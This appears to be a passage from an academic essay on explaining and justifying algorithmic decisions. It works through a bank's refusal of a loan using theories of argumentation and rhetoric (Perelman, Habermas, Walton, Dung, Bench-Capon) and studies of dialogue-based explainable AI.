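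Perelman's and Habermas's theories fit together less obviously than Tajouri and colleagues suggest. From Perelman they take the ideas that argument is a search for what will convince, that it proceeds gradually, that it should suit the recipient's needs and expectations, and that no argument is binding in itself. But a speaker who looks for whatever will work on a particular listener may be engaging in what Habermas calls strategic action. The theories are compatible if the bank first settles which reasons it is prepared to defend to anyone and then picks those that answer the applicant's concerns, but they conflict if it starts from what she is likely to believe.

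In *Explanations as Discourse*, an earlier attempt to apply Habermas to algorithmic decisions, Afrashteh, Someh and Davern (2020) start from his ideal speech situation, in which people take part as equals, without coercion, and everyone may question others' claims and express their own needs. They derive three conditions for how firms should explain their algorithms to customers: equal participation, balanced communication (customers can question and negotiate) and visible reasoning. They predict that customers will gain transparency and trust, while firms will gain more engaged customers and less risk to their reputation, but they leave these predictions for later research to test. The predicted benefits to firms also show how easily strategic aims can enter such a discussion, because a firm that explains itself to protect its reputation is acting strategically unless the customer's objections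 can change what it does.

Afrashteh and colleagues report an experiment on financial analysis from 2000 in which experienced professionals asked a system for its reasoning steps more often than novices did, and for justifications less often. "Justification" there meant the expert knowledge behind a conclusion, which is narrower than the sense used here. Still, most loan applicants are novices, and they would probably not ask first for a trace of the model's steps.

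### Four models for one refusal

Tajouri and colleagues distinguish four models of explanation and justification: technical, norm-oriented, expressive and communicative. They base these mainly on Habermas's types of action. A decision-maker can use any of them to explain a decision or to justify it. The table shows what the bank might write to our applicant in each case.

| Model | Explanation | Justification |
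|---|---|---|
| Technical | "The model estimated a 90% chance that you would not repay, mainly because of two missed payments, and we refuse anyone above 60%." | "We tested the model on borrowers it had not seen before, and its estimates closely matched the share who failed to repay." |
| Norm-oriented | "We set the limit at 60% because our supervisor told lenders to stop making loans that would probably fail." | "A responsible lender does not give people debts that would leave them without enough to live on." |
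| Expressive | "We chose a low limit because we would rather turn away some good customers than lose money on bad ones." | "Like you, we believe that people should borrow only what they are sure they can pay back." |
| Communicative | "You asked whether we considered your illness: we did not, because the model has no information about why people miss payments." | "We accept that you were ill, but you have been paying on time for only three months, and we think a lender may wait for a longer record; do you disagree?" |

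The technical explanation is the descriptive explanation of the previous section. The technical justification defends the refusal by appealing to the scientific quality of the system behind it. Tajouri and colleagues expect this justification to fail with lay people, who may not understand it or, if they do, may not find it convincing. Our applicant would have good reason to be unconvinced. If the estimate of 90% is accurate, about ten in every hundred applicants like her would repay. She believes she is one of those ten, and accuracy doesn't explain why they should be refused a loan for resembling the other ninety.

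A norm-oriented explanation reports which norms guided the people who built the system. A norm-oriented justification argues that the outcome complies with a norm, which may have played no part in the design. Tajouri and colleagues regard this freedom as a strength, because the bank can appeal to whichever norm the recipient is most likely to share. But the bank may then cite a norm that it doesn't follow, even if the norm is a good one. If it tells our applicant that nobody on her income could live on what the instalments would leave, she can reply that it lends to customers with the same income and a clean record.

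She may be dissatisfied even if the bank does follow the norm. Tajouri and colleagues note that a legal decision may not seem fair, and that a serious personal loss can outweigh legality in the recipient's overall judgement. They therefore want a norm-oriented justification to show in detail why a generally acceptable norm had this effect on this person.

In the expressive model, the explanation gives the motives and values that the designers put into the system, perhaps without noticing. The justification appeals to motives and values the recipient recognises as her own. Whether the two sets of values coincide is an empirical question, and Tajouri and colleagues say that the justification will fail if they don't. In the table they differ, because the bank chose a low limit to avoid losses but appeals to the applicant's prudence. She may well agree that people should borrow cautiously but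 reply that this was her decision to make. The model also departs from Habermas, for whom expressing oneself raises a claim to sincerity. An expressive justification, as the four describe it, has to match the recipient's values, but the bank need not hold those values itself.

The communicative model requires an exchange. The bank uses argument to help the applicant understand how the system works, or to establish that the refusal was legitimate, and her replies affect what the bank says next. Tajouri and colleagues give a similar example, in which an applicant objects that a short illness caused his defaults and that he has since paid everything on time. The system concedes that the general rule about people with several defaults may not hold for him, and offers a review. The concession matters only because a review can follow. A chat window that could only restate the rule in friendlier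 words would only appear communicative.

They consider this model the most promising when the two sides' interests diverge, and they recommend it for French university admissions based on their study of that system. A justification needs some common ground, and the other models need it to exist in advance. A technical justification works on people who trust the science, a norm-oriented one on people who share the norm, and an expressive one on people who share the values. In a conversation, the bank can first find out what the applicant accepts and then argue from that.

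That advantage suggests that the communicative model belongs in a different category from the other three. Those each offer a different kind of reason, corresponding roughly to Habermas's claims to truth, rightness and sincerity. The communicative model concerns how people exchange reasons of any kind. In the table, the bank's communicative justification combines a fact about three months of payments with a norm about what a lender may do. So a bank can cite its credit policy within a conversation, as long as it is ready to discuss whatever it cites.

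Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer hold the closest view to this one. They also separate explanation from justification, but they hold that a justification must refer to a norm outside the system, such as a law or an ethical principle. Tajouri and colleagues think instead that a justification doesn't need an outside norm and that it seeks the recipient's agreement. They illustrate Henin and Le Métayer's view with a bank that refuses a loan under a rule capping debt at 45% of income. The applicant has just found a permanent job and asks the bank to take it into account, but the bank answers that it must treat everyone alike. In Henin and Le Métayer's sense, the bank has justified the refusal if the rule is valid and the bank applied it correctly. Tajouri and colleagues think the bank must still persuade the applicant, whose request it hasn't really addressed.

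### Credibility, emotion and public life

People respond to more than the content of an argument. In *Rhetorical XAI*, Liu, Su and Lease (2025) use Aristotle's three sources of persuasion to review research on the design of explanations. Logos is the reasoning, ethos is the credibility of whoever presents it, and pathos is its appeal to the audience's emotions. They say a real diamond may look fake in the hands of someone in severe financial hardship, and a plain truth may not get through to a child having a tantrum. They regard an explanation as something people design for an effect, never as a neutral readout of the model.

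The bank could improve the reasoning it gives our applicant by drawing a line marked with the 0.6 limit and her score with and without the missed payments. It could gain credibility by having the letter signed by a named loan officer who has read her file. And it could appeal to her feelings by opening with her illness and what she needed the money for. A sympathetic opening can truthfully show her that somebody considered her circumstances, but if nobody did, it wins her agreement without giving her a reason to agree.

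Liu and colleagues go further than Perelman and Habermas by counting emotional and even irrational persuasion among the effects designers should study. They warn that the same techniques can produce "dark patterns", designs that deceive users for someone else's benefit. They also differ in mainly wanting explanations to show why an AI system merits use, and they are thinking mostly of people who can choose whether to adopt it. Our applicant didn't choose the bank's model. An argument that the model is cheaper and more accurate than a loan officer might show that the bank should use it, but not that the bank should have refused her.

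*Rhetorical XAI* treats the audience as a user with a task, whereas Reijers (2026), in *Explainable AI as a Rhetorical Technology*, thinks of the audience as citizens. Reijers agrees with critics who suspect that explainable AI is rhetoric, but denies that this condemns it. Plato attacked rhetoric and Aristotle defended it, and Reijers treats it as a drug that can poison political life or cure it. Courts, public ceremonies and assemblies all need people to speak persuasively. For Reijers, whether explanations of AI decisions do a society good depends on whether they cultivate the civic virtues that suit the setting, meaning the qualities people need to live well as members of a political community. Reijers, whose examples include credit scoring, warns of domination, conformism and political recalcitrance. One can imagine conformism arising if refusal letters keep listing the habits the model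 rewards, and some people arrange their lives to suit it and stop asking whether it rewards the right ones.

Reijers, Matzner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Explainability, Temporality, and Civic Virtue*, had already linked kinds of explanation to Aristotle's three kinds of speech. Forensic speech, as in a trial, is about what happened. Epideictic speech praises or blames in the present. Deliberative speech is about what to do in the future. They place credit scoring with the past, because it builds a reputation from recorded events, and conclude that explanations of it must meet standards of historical proof. This fits part of our case well, because the bank should be able to prove that she missed the payments. But the bank is also predicting that she won't repay and applying a policy about whom to lend to, and both concern the future.

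### How the view differs from description

A description accounts for the refusal, while an argument supports the claim that the refusal was right. An argument therefore requires the bank to defend the 0.6 limit. This defence has no fixed end, because the applicant could go on to question the use of credit records or the charging of interest. It ends where she and the bank find something they both accept, so it can also be shorter than a full description. An applicant who accepts the bank's policy and doubts only one of the missed payments needs to see little more than the record of that payment.

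They also differ on what counts as success. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) draws a related contrast from the philosophy of science between explanation as the correct answer to a why-question and explanation as a good answer for a particular audience. Suppose a kindergartner asks a biomedical researcher why his brother has Down's syndrome, and the researcher hands him a recent scientific paper. The paper contains the correct answer, but the boy can't understand it.

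This example shows that the audience matters to understanding. A defender of description can grant that, but agreement is a further step. Tajouri and colleagues report that the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton proposed a test for understanding, in which someone has understood an explanation when she can answer new, related questions. We could ask our applicant whether a person with her income and a clean record would have got the loan. If she says yes, she has understood something about the model. No such question would test whether her agreement is well founded. For that, we would have to ask whether she agrees and then examine her reasons.

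The communicative model blurs this distinction. Tajouri and colleagues say that an explanation in that model succeeds when the recipient finds it intelligible, relevant and consistent with her expectations and mental picture of how things work. The last condition is a mistake if they mean it strictly. An applicant who believes a high income guarantees a loan needs an explanation that contradicts that belief. The condition would give the bank a reason to leave her error uncorrected, which is the danger Herman saw in judging explanations by how users respond to them.

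An auditor with access to the model can check a descriptive explanation without meeting the applicant. But only the applicant can say whether an argument has persuaded her, so the bank can't certify its justification before sending it. If a lender used one program to write descriptive explanations for ten thousand refused applicants, an auditor could vouch for all of them by testing the program. Testing wouldn't be enough for letters meant to persuade, because the same wording may persuade some applicants but not others with identical files.

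Testing the model can refute an explanation meant as a description. An explanation meant as an argument can fail even if everything in it is true of the model, because the applicant may raise an objection that the bank can't answer. On this view, a mismatch with the model doesn't by itself defeat the argument, since the bank may appeal to a norm that the system never applied. A false statement about the applicant's record still defeats it, because she can challenge that statement.

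The 2018 paper asks those who make trust the only goal why they wouldn't give oncologists a hypnotising explanation if it got more of them to trust an AI's diagnoses. Someone who judges explanations by their truth can reject it at once. A follower of Perelman can reject it too, but only by ruling out the means, since a hypnotist uses words as a direct force on the mind rather than as communication. For Habermas, the trouble is that a hypnotised doctor can't assess or challenge what she hears. These last two objections depend on how the agreement came about, so someone who looks only at whether the doctor agrees has no grounds for rejecting the hypnotising explanation.

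### Agreeing with a decision and having reason to agree

Whether Tajouri and colleagues can use these answers depends on what they mean by a successful justification. They write that a justification succeeds when the recipient "finds the decision legitimate", and they treat this as equivalent to the reasons being ones that "can be endorsed through reasoned deliberation", even if the outcome is bad for her. These criteria differ because the first tests acceptance and the second tests acceptability, and Govier's lecture audience showed that reasons can meet one without meeting the other.

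Their text supports both readings. They say that decisions must be justified in the eyes of recipients, and they allow that a recipient may give a personal loss more weight than legality, which points to acceptance. But in their model letter, a bank explains that its income threshold protects applicants from risks they can't bear, and it offers other products to people who fall just short. They call the letter a justification because a reasonable person could accept its reasons while disagreeing with the outcome, and nobody in the example asks the applicant what she thinks. They also object that an insincere justification doesn't give a sincere account of a decision's legitimacy, which would be an odd objection if only agreement mattered.

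If success means acceptance, the applicant is the judge, which sets this view apart. Success is then a fact about her psychology, which researchers can measure with a questionnaire and which may change overnight. Two people with the same file and the same letter may react differently, in which case the bank has justified its decision to one of them and not to the other. That isn't absurd, since we justify decisions to particular people, but the refusal can hardly have been right in one case and wrong in the other. A defender therefore has to distinguish justifying a decision successfully from the decision's being right. The bank could also never succeed with an applicant whom no reason could move, and would succeed trivially with one who trusts banks blindly. The hypnotising explanation would succeed too, unless the view adds a condition on how the bank may win the applicant's acceptance.

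If an explanation succeeds by being acceptable on reasoned deliberation, the hypnotist fails and nobody can veto an explanation by refusing to listen. The bank can also know what to aim for before it hears from the applicant. But someone has to decide what counts as reasoned deliberation, and above all whose deliberation it is. If it is the applicant's own, based on her values and all the relevant facts, the bank would have to show that its reasons could persuade someone who shares those values. An applicant who values her independence could then reject a refusal "for her own protection" that a more cautious person would welcome. However, her actual "no" would no longer be final, because the bank or a court may reply that she would agree if she thought harder. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca feared this move when they described how arguers dismiss the people they fail to convince.

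If the deliberation is instead that of any reasonable person, as the remark about the model letter suggests, then the view is close to its rival, on which reasons must meet public norms whether or not the recipient agrees. Tajouri and colleagues could still say that the norm doesn't have to be written in a law or code. But what reasonable people could accept is also a standard outside the applicant, so Tajouri and colleagues would disagree with Henin and Le Métayer only about which outside standards count.

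A stricter reading would combine the tests, so that the bank succeeds only if the applicant comes to agree because she has weighed good reasons. This reading fits the communicative model best, and it gives that model's dialogue a purpose, since the bank can't learn why she agrees without talking to her. It is also the hardest to satisfy. If the bank refused her for excellent reasons and set them out clearly in a letter she never answered, it would not yet have justified its decision to her.

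## How an argument for a decision can be defeated, and why it depends on the audience

If the bank has to argue with the applicant, it needs to know when an objection from her defeats its argument and when a reply restores it. Logicians and computer scientists have defined both precisely enough for a program to check. They study defeasible arguments, which support a conclusion but can fail when someone adds information. For example, the bank might argue that people with two missed payments usually default, and she has missed two, so she will probably default. If the bank then learns that she was ill at the time, both premises can still be true, but they no longer support the conclusion. A mathematical proof can't fail this way, because adding premises never makes a valid deduction invalid.

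### Questions that suspend an argument

Many everyday arguments follow recurring patterns, which argumentation theorists call schemes. *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (2002) credits Douglas Walton with identifying 25 schemes for common kinds of defeasible reasoning. Each scheme comes with critical questions about where arguments of that kind are usually weak.

The best-known example is the argument from expert opinion. Its three premises are that someone is an expert in a field, that the expert asserts something, and that the assertion lies within that field. It concludes that the assertion is plausibly true. The expert is usually a person, such as a doctor or an engineer, but bank staff who rely on a credit score reason in much the same way. They assume that the model predicts credit risk well, and the applicant's score indicates a high risk, so they conclude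 that she is probably a bad risk. The applicant could adapt Walton's six critical questions to challenge this argument.

| Critical question | What the applicant could ask |
|---|---|
| How credible is the expert? | How often are the model's estimates right? |
| Is this the expert's field? | Did you test the model on people who had been ill? |
| What exactly did the expert assert? | Does "fail to repay" include paying a month late? |
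| Is the expert trustworthy? | Does the firm that sold you the model gain from high scores? |
| Do other experts agree? | Would another lender's model also give me 0.9? |
| What evidence is there? | Which of my records did the model use? |

If an argument fits a scheme and the listener accepts its premises, she has to accept the conclusion provisionally. If she then asks a critical question, the argument lapses until the other side answers. So the applicant only has to ask whether the model is right about people who have been ill, and the bank has to reply. She doesn't have to show that the model is wrong, which she could hardly do without access to it. This rule helps whoever knows less, but it also makes stalling easy, because six questions that take a minute to ask may take a week to answer.

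Walton (2014) concludes in *On a Razor's Edge* that questioning expert opinion critically is better than accepting or rejecting it on trust alone. An applicant who dismisses the score because they think computers can't understand people, and a clerk who believes it because they think computers don't make mistakes, both judge the score without questioning it.

### Attack and defence

The bank may answer a critical question, and the applicant may dispute the answer. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, worked out which arguments survive such an exchange. He starts from the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best, and illustrates it with two people whose countries are at war. One says the other's government is blocking negotiations by refusing to recognise his own. The other replies that the refusal is mutual. The first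 then says that the other's government is a terrorist one, which would justify his own government's refusal to recognise it. If the exchange ends there, the first speaker has won, whether or not the accusation is true, because nobody has disputed it.

Dung's argumentation framework has only two parts, a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. It leaves out what the arguments are about and how their premises support their conclusions. The rest follows from a few definitions:

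- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member.
- A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that nobody can enlarge without making it inadmissible.

We can also find the accepted arguments more cautiously. Let $F(S)$ be the set of all arguments that the set $S$ defends. We start with the empty set, which defends only the arguments that nothing attacks, and apply $F$ repeatedly until it adds nothing new. Dung calls the result the grounded extension.

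Suppose the bank and the applicant make four moves, each attacking the one before.

| Move | Argument | Accepted arguments | The refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: refuse her, because people with two missed payments usually default | A | stands |
| 2 | B: she missed them because of an illness and has since repaid them | B | falls |
| 3 | C: she has filed no proof of this | A and C | returns |
| 4 | D: here are the doctor's letter and the receipts | B and D | falls |

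After the third move, nothing attacks C, so $F(\varnothing)=\{C\}$. C defends A by attacking B, A's only attacker, so $F(\{C\})=\{A,C\}$. Applying $F$ again adds nothing. After the fourth move, only D has no attacker, so $F(\varnothing)=\{D\}$. D defends B by attacking C, which gives $\{B,D\}$. The argument for refusing her is out because an accepted argument attacks it and no accepted argument defends it. The framework's only preferred extension is also $\{B,D\}$, so a bold reasoner and a cautious one agree about the case.

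The refusal "falls" only in the sense that the bank has no surviving argument for it. None of the four is an argument for lending. Whether the bank must then lend depends on who has the burden of proof, which Dung's definitions don't cover.

Dung calls an argument "acceptable" relative to a set of arguments if the set defends it. This is much narrower than deserving agreement, because it depends only on the arguments that someone has put forward. If the applicant never mentions her illness, A remains accepted, however good an objection the illness would have been. A refusal letter that names her income but not the missed payments would give her no reason to mention the illness.

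### Arguments that attack each other

A chain of replies ends with an argument that nothing attacks, but some disputes are circular. Dung's example is the Nixon diamond. Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests he was not a pacifist, and he was a Quaker, which suggests he was one. Each argument attacks the other and so defends itself against it. There are two preferred extensions, one for each argument, and the grounded extension is empty.

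The loan dispute can take this form even when both sides agree on all the facts. The bank argues that it should refuse the loan because it applies one rule to everyone. The applicant argues that the bank should grant it because it should judge applicants by their present circumstances. Dung's definitions allow a person to accept either argument but give no reason to prefer one. The bank still has to decide whether to lend, whereas a historian can leave open the question of whether Nixon was a pacifist.

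*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) extended Dung's theory to deal with this, using Perelman's idea that an argument is addressed to an audience. Bench-Capon considers arguments of the form "do this in these circumstances, because it would promote something good". The applicant could attack the bank's argument by denying the circumstances, perhaps because her real score is below 0.6. She could deny that refusing her promotes equal treatment, perhaps because the bank makes exceptions for wealthy customers. Or she could propose another policy that treats people just as equally, such as hearing everyone's reasons for missing payments. She could also say that equal treatment isn't worth promoting, or that judging people by their circumstances matters more. Bench-Capon assumes that both sides regard all the values as good and disagree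 only about their ranking. For example, people who want higher taxes to promote equality and people who want lower taxes to promote enterprise may agree about what each policy would do, and like both results.

He therefore labels each argument with the value it promotes and distinguishes attack from defeat. For an audience $a$,

$$x \text{ defeats } y \iff x \text{ attacks } y \text{ and } a \text{ does not rank } v(y) \text{ above } v(x),$$

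where $v(x)$ is the value that $x$ promotes. To find out what an audience accepts, we delete the attacks that fail and then apply Dung's definitions to the remaining ones.

In the loan dispute, the bank's argument promotes equal treatment and the applicant's promotes attention to individual circumstances. An audience that ranks equal treatment first accepts only "refuse", because the applicant's attack on the bank's argument fails and the bank's attack on hers succeeds. An audience that ranks individual circumstances first accepts only "grant", because the bank's attack fails and the applicant's succeeds. For an audience with no preference between the two values, both attacks succeed, as they do in Dung's framework.

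An argument is subjectively acceptable if at least one audience can accept it, and objectively acceptable if every audience must accept it, however that audience ranks the values. Each argument in the loan dispute is acceptable to at least one audience but not to all. An argument that no audience can accept is indefensible. "Objectively" is a strong word here, since an argument can qualify simply because nobody has yet thought of the objection that would defeat it.

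Bench-Capon uses a case from legal philosophy to show how people who rank values differently can still agree. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. One argument is that he may do so to save his life. An objection is that he infringes her property rights, and the reply is that he doesn't if he compensates her. Given these arguments, every audience has to accept that he may take the insulin and that he must pay. A further argument is that a man too poor to pay should still be allowed to live, so payment can't be a condition, even for those who can afford it. Audiences that rank life above property now drop the duty to pay, but every audience still accepts that he may take the insulin. Persuading those who dropped the duty that Hal must pay would require an argument about life, because they would not be moved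 by another about property.

The bank can apply the same lesson by telling the applicant, "We have looked at your present circumstances, and the instalments would leave you without enough for food." This argument attacks "grant" and appeals to the value that she ranks first, so the attack succeeds for every audience. "Grant" was the only argument attacking "one rule for everyone", so both of the bank's arguments are now acceptable to every audience, including hers. She can be persuaded without changing her values, but the bank has to be right about her budget.

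Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank first. Otherwise, an audience could dismiss an awkward fact by ranking another value above it. If the applicant proves that the record of a missed payment belongs to someone else, the bank can't defend an argument based on that record by citing its commitment to equal treatment.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021), in *Value-based Argumentation*, defend this difference between facts and values with an idea from the philosopher John Searle. Beliefs about the present and the past have to fit the world as it is, so disagreement about them should end once people have enough information. When people decide what to do, they try to make the world fit what they want, and rational people can want different things. According to Atkinson and Bench-Capon, almost a fifth of US Supreme Court cases end in a five-to-four vote, and nobody concludes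 that four of the judges were irrational. So the bank and the applicant may agree on how many payments she missed and still disagree about whether to overlook them.

The model is crude for loan decisions because a higher-ranked value always prevails, no matter how little of it is at stake. An audience that ranks equal treatment first must accept a refusal that avoids a trivial inequality, even if the applicant loses her home as a result. Most people would also consider how much of each value is at stake, which a ranking doesn't record.

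Checking whether every audience would accept an argument can also take a lot of work. Two values can be strictly ranked in only two ways, but five can be ranked in 120. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that the general problem is as hard as the corresponding one in Dung's theory, for which nobody knows an efficient method. Bench-Capon expects the number of values to be small in practice.

### Rules for the conversation

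A framework records which arguments attack which, but two people who argue also need rules about who may say what. Walton and the logician Erik Krabbe classify dialogues by their starting situation and the participants' aims. A persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinion, and each side wants the other to concede. An information-seeking dialogue starts when one person wants to know something the other knows. The applicant who asks "Which of my records did you use?" is seeking information, but if she says "You shouldn't have refused me", she is starting a persuasion dialogue.

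The logician Henry Prakken and others have written formal rules for persuasion. In a typical system, each move allows some replies that continue the dispute and others that concede.

| Move | Reply that continues the dispute | Reply that gives way |
|---|---|---|
| "The refusal was right." | "Why?" | "I agree." |
| "Why?" | "Because you missed two payments." | "I withdraw the claim." |
| "Because you missed two payments." | "Why do you think I missed them?" or a counter-argument | "I accept that reason." |

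Whatever speakers assert or concede becomes a commitment, whether or not they believe it. The other side can hold them to it until they openly withdraw it. Once the bank concedes that the doctor's letter is genuine, it can't then argue that no proof has been filed.

A speaker's commitments can also leave them with no rational reply. Suppose an applicant argues that the bank should look at her file again because her payment record, if accurate, shows recent payments that the model ignored. The bank replies that the record may not be accurate. Then the bank should look again to correct it, she says. The bank can't go back to claiming that the record is accurate, because it has just questioned that. Bench-Capon describes an exchange with this structure and concludes that the opponent should be persuaded. He adds that this is closer to coercion than to persuasion, because no rational reply is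 left. In a dispute about values, there usually is one.

The rules must also settle the burden of proof, which determines who has to support a claim and who loses if nobody does. The four moves in the earlier table implicitly put this burden on the applicant. "She has filed no proof" defeats her claim about the illness only if she had to prove it. If the bank instead had to show that her missed payments were typical of people who default, the lack of a doctor's letter would be no objection. C would then not attack B, and the refusal would have stayed defeated after the second move. Who bears the burden can therefore decide a case when neither side has evidence.

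There are two common ways to decide who has won. Under the first, the bank wins if the applicant concedes that the refusal was right, and she wins if the bank withdraws that claim. Under the second, a judge or a program applies definitions like Dung's to the arguments made by the time the exchange stops. The results can differ: if the applicant has produced her proof but is tired of arguing and says "Fine, you're right", the bank wins under the first rule and loses under the second. The first rule measures acceptance, while the second comes closer to measuring acceptability but can only take into account the arguments that people happened to make.

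An information-seeking dialogue ends when the person who asked has heard enough. Nobody wins or loses, and the other side never has to concede anything. A bank that offers applicants a conversation about their refusals should therefore tell them whether they can defeat its argument for refusing them.

### A dialogue game tested with users

*Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, published in *Argument and Computation*, describes a set of dialogue rules and a test of them with users. A program begins by stating a prediction, for example that a certain beer is a Blanche. The user can then ask why it is a Blanche or why it isn't another style, request a definition or the numbers behind a word such as "low", or say that an explanation is unsatisfactory and ask for another. The program and the user take turns until the user accepts or rejects the prediction.

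The researchers collected 60 dialogues, some of them from the same people. Of these, 37 were about beer, 14 about the positions of basketball players, and nine about thyroid disease. Dialogues took about seven minutes and 14 moves on average. Users asked for an explanation in 57 of them, making 331 requests in total. Only one user accepted the prediction straight after learning which facts had led to it. Most accepted it after a counterfactual, such as that the beer would be a Porter if its colour were brown. But the program's first counterfactual often didn't satisfy users, and they asked for an alternative to nearly half of the 76 it gave.

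This is good evidence that people want to ask follow-up questions, and that the explanation a program ranks first may not be the one they need. It is much weaker evidence that the dialogue helps them judge a prediction. Almost all the users eventually accepted the prediction, but the researchers had chosen three test cases in which it was correct, so nobody had a wrong one to detect. The basketball model was right only 54% of the time in testing. One person who discussed its prediction admitted to knowing nothing about basketball but found the explanations convincing. Another wrote that "the system had the numbers, so I believed it from start to finish". Walton's critical questions would have been useful to these people, but the rules had no move for asking how accurate the model was, which a user in one of the beer dialogues suggested adding.

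An information-seeking dialogue under these rules is also far from an argument about a decision. The user can reject the prediction but can't give a reason, and the program has no move for withdrawing the prediction. The researchers let users challenge an explanation but not the data behind it, because they say nobody can claim that such data are invalid. That may be reasonable for the colour of a beer, but in lending the data are often what is in dispute, as when a clerk has typed 900 instead of 1,900. Our applicant could use this game to find out that her missed payments counted against her, but she couldn't submit the doctor's letter.

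The same paper mentions a more flexible design by Sassoon and colleagues, which switches between information-seeking, persuasion and joint deliberation depending on how much the two sides agree. A bank would need something like this because an applicant may start by asking what happened and object only after she finds out.

### Premises that people leave out

Formal systems need every premise stated, but people rarely state them all. In *What do you base that conclusion on?*, Berman (2026) examined 12 medical dialogues from Norwegian consultations, a Swedish textbook and American operating theatres. Berman rewrote each as a conversation between a person and a program to find out what abilities a program would need to explain itself as a doctor does.

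In one consultation, a doctor suggests a lung X-ray. When the patient asks why, he says that her blood oxygen is a bit lower than expected. He doesn't say that low oxygen can indicate a lung problem or that an X-ray might reveal it, so she has to ask what low oxygen could be a sign of. In the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's terms, the doctor has given a datum, a fact about this case, but no warrant, the general rule that connects the fact to the conclusion. People in Berman's dialogues consistently gave one or the other and left the listener to supply the rest. An argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme.

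The sample is small, and Berman found the Norwegian dialogues by searching for the word "why", so the sample can't show how common each habit is. A transcript also can't confirm whether the doctors' stated reasons were their real ones. But the dialogues show that a natural explanation can depend heavily on what the listener is able to fill in.

A refusal letter that says "You have two recent missed payments" leaves out two warrants. One is that people who miss payments tend to default, and the other is that a bank should refuse people who will probably default. Berman finds the same two steps in the X-ray case, where low oxygen suggests a possible lung problem and that possibility justifies the X-ray. The applicant's illness is a reason not to apply the first warrant to her, while a complaint about the 0.6 limit concerns the second. She might not raise either objection if she doesn't notice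 that the letter relies on these warrants.

### Getting arguments out of a model

A program can supply the first warrant if the model behind it is simple enough. In *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Berman gives a method for linear models, which multiply each fact by a fixed coefficient and add up the results:

$$\hat y=\beta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\beta_i X_i$$

Each $X_i$ is a fact measured on a scale where 0 is the average, each $\beta_i$ is its coefficient, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. Suppose a bank uses such a model with $\beta_0=0$ and counts a positive result as high risk. The table shows how the bank might treat an applicant.

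| Fact | Her value | Coefficient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Income | −1 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Years in current job | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The products add up to 1.2, so the claim is that she is a high risk. The facts with positive products are data for the claim, and the size of each product is the strength of the argument from that fact. A program would first show her that she has missed more payments than most people. If she didn't see why that mattered, it would use the sign of the coefficient to give the warrant, which is that people who miss more payments are statistically more likely to default. Her years in her current job count against the claim, and an honest explanation would include that if she asked.

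Berman argues that LIME and SHAP can't provide warrants, because they report that a fact mattered in one case without giving the general rule. For a linear model, the products in the table are the same Shapley values SHAP would give if we compare the applicant with an average person, since changing one fact has the same effect whatever the others are. The warrant comes from also knowing that the model is linear, so that more missed payments always raise the estimated risk. The readable rule, with its extra penalty for having both a low income and missed payments, isn't linear in these two facts, but it supports the same warrant because missed payments raise the score at either level of income, though the strength of the argument varies with income. If missed payments raised the risk for some people and lowered it for others, the program couldn't give this warrant.

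Stating a warrant lets the listener dispute it. Berman built a game in which a program guesses whether people are introverted from their taste in music, and defends its guesses by stating its warrants. A player who knows which energetic songs someone likes may decide that the general rule doesn't hold for that person. The loan applicant makes the same kind of objection when she says that her missed payments, unlike most people's, were caused by an illness she has recovered from.

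In 2024 Berman knew of no evidence that arguments of this kind improve people's decisions. In a workshop for the 2026 thesis, orthopaedic surgeons found such explanations informative and could interpret them correctly, but this does not show that the explanations improve their decisions.

The coefficients, like any description of a model, don't show that the bank should refuse a high-risk applicant. Someone at the bank has to supply that warrant, and might choose one that merely sounds good. Berman imagines an insurance agency that denies a man sickness benefit and tells him that he could do other work, when the caseworker actually suspects him of fraud because of where he lives. The stated reason is an argument for the decision but doesn't explain why it was made.

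### Who decides what counts as an attack

Dung's calculation takes the list of attacks as given, and that list can determine the outcome. In the loan example, B attacks A only if illness and repayment make a future default less likely. A credit analyst might reply that illnesses recur, so B gives no reason to doubt A. If we remove only that attack, the accepted arguments after the fourth move are A, B and D. The bank then accepts that she was ill, that she has repaid and that she has proved it, but still refuses her the loan.

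The bank could partly check whether the attack belongs on the list by measuring how often past borrowers defaulted after catching up on payments they had missed through illness. Critical questions also help, because they identify kinds of objection that an argument has to face. But someone still has to judge whether a particular reply answers the question, and if the bank uses its own software to judge, the bank is deciding which objections to its own decision count.

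Choosing the values raises a similar problem. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say this choice is generally part of formulating the problem. Some researchers have taken values from psychological theories, such as Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, but most draw up a list for the case at hand. If the bank's list contains only equal treatment and financial prudence, the applicant can't express her view by ranking them. The bank might also prefer one rule for everyone mainly because individual review is expensive, but label its argument "equal treatment" instead of "low costs". It may then win over an audience that would have rejected the real reason.

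Bench-Capon suggests that people may reveal how they rank values as they argue, which would let a program work out what each of them should accept. This doesn't settle whose ranking should decide the case, which anyone building an argumentation framework for contesting decisions must also choose. If the applicant's ranking decides, two people with identical files may be owed different answers because they care about different things. If the bank's ranking decides, an applicant's objection can fail simply because the bank ranks its own values first. In court, a judge's ranking has some authority because, on Perelman's account, the judge is guided by the values that the legislature wants to protect. A bank's credit committee can cite the law on some questions, but it may have only its own preferences for deciding how much an illness should excuse.

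## The view that reasons must meet public norms and be open to challenge

If neither the bank's values nor the applicant's should settle how much an illness excuses, the standard has to come from outside their conversation. Some writers look for it in laws, ethical principles and public policies. They think the refusal is justified if it meets these norms, whatever she thinks of it. Others mainly want an explanation to help her find mistakes and get them corrected. Both groups agree with Tajouri and colleagues that the bank owes her more than a description of its model, but they deny that her agreement shows whether the bank has met that obligation.

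### Norms from outside the system

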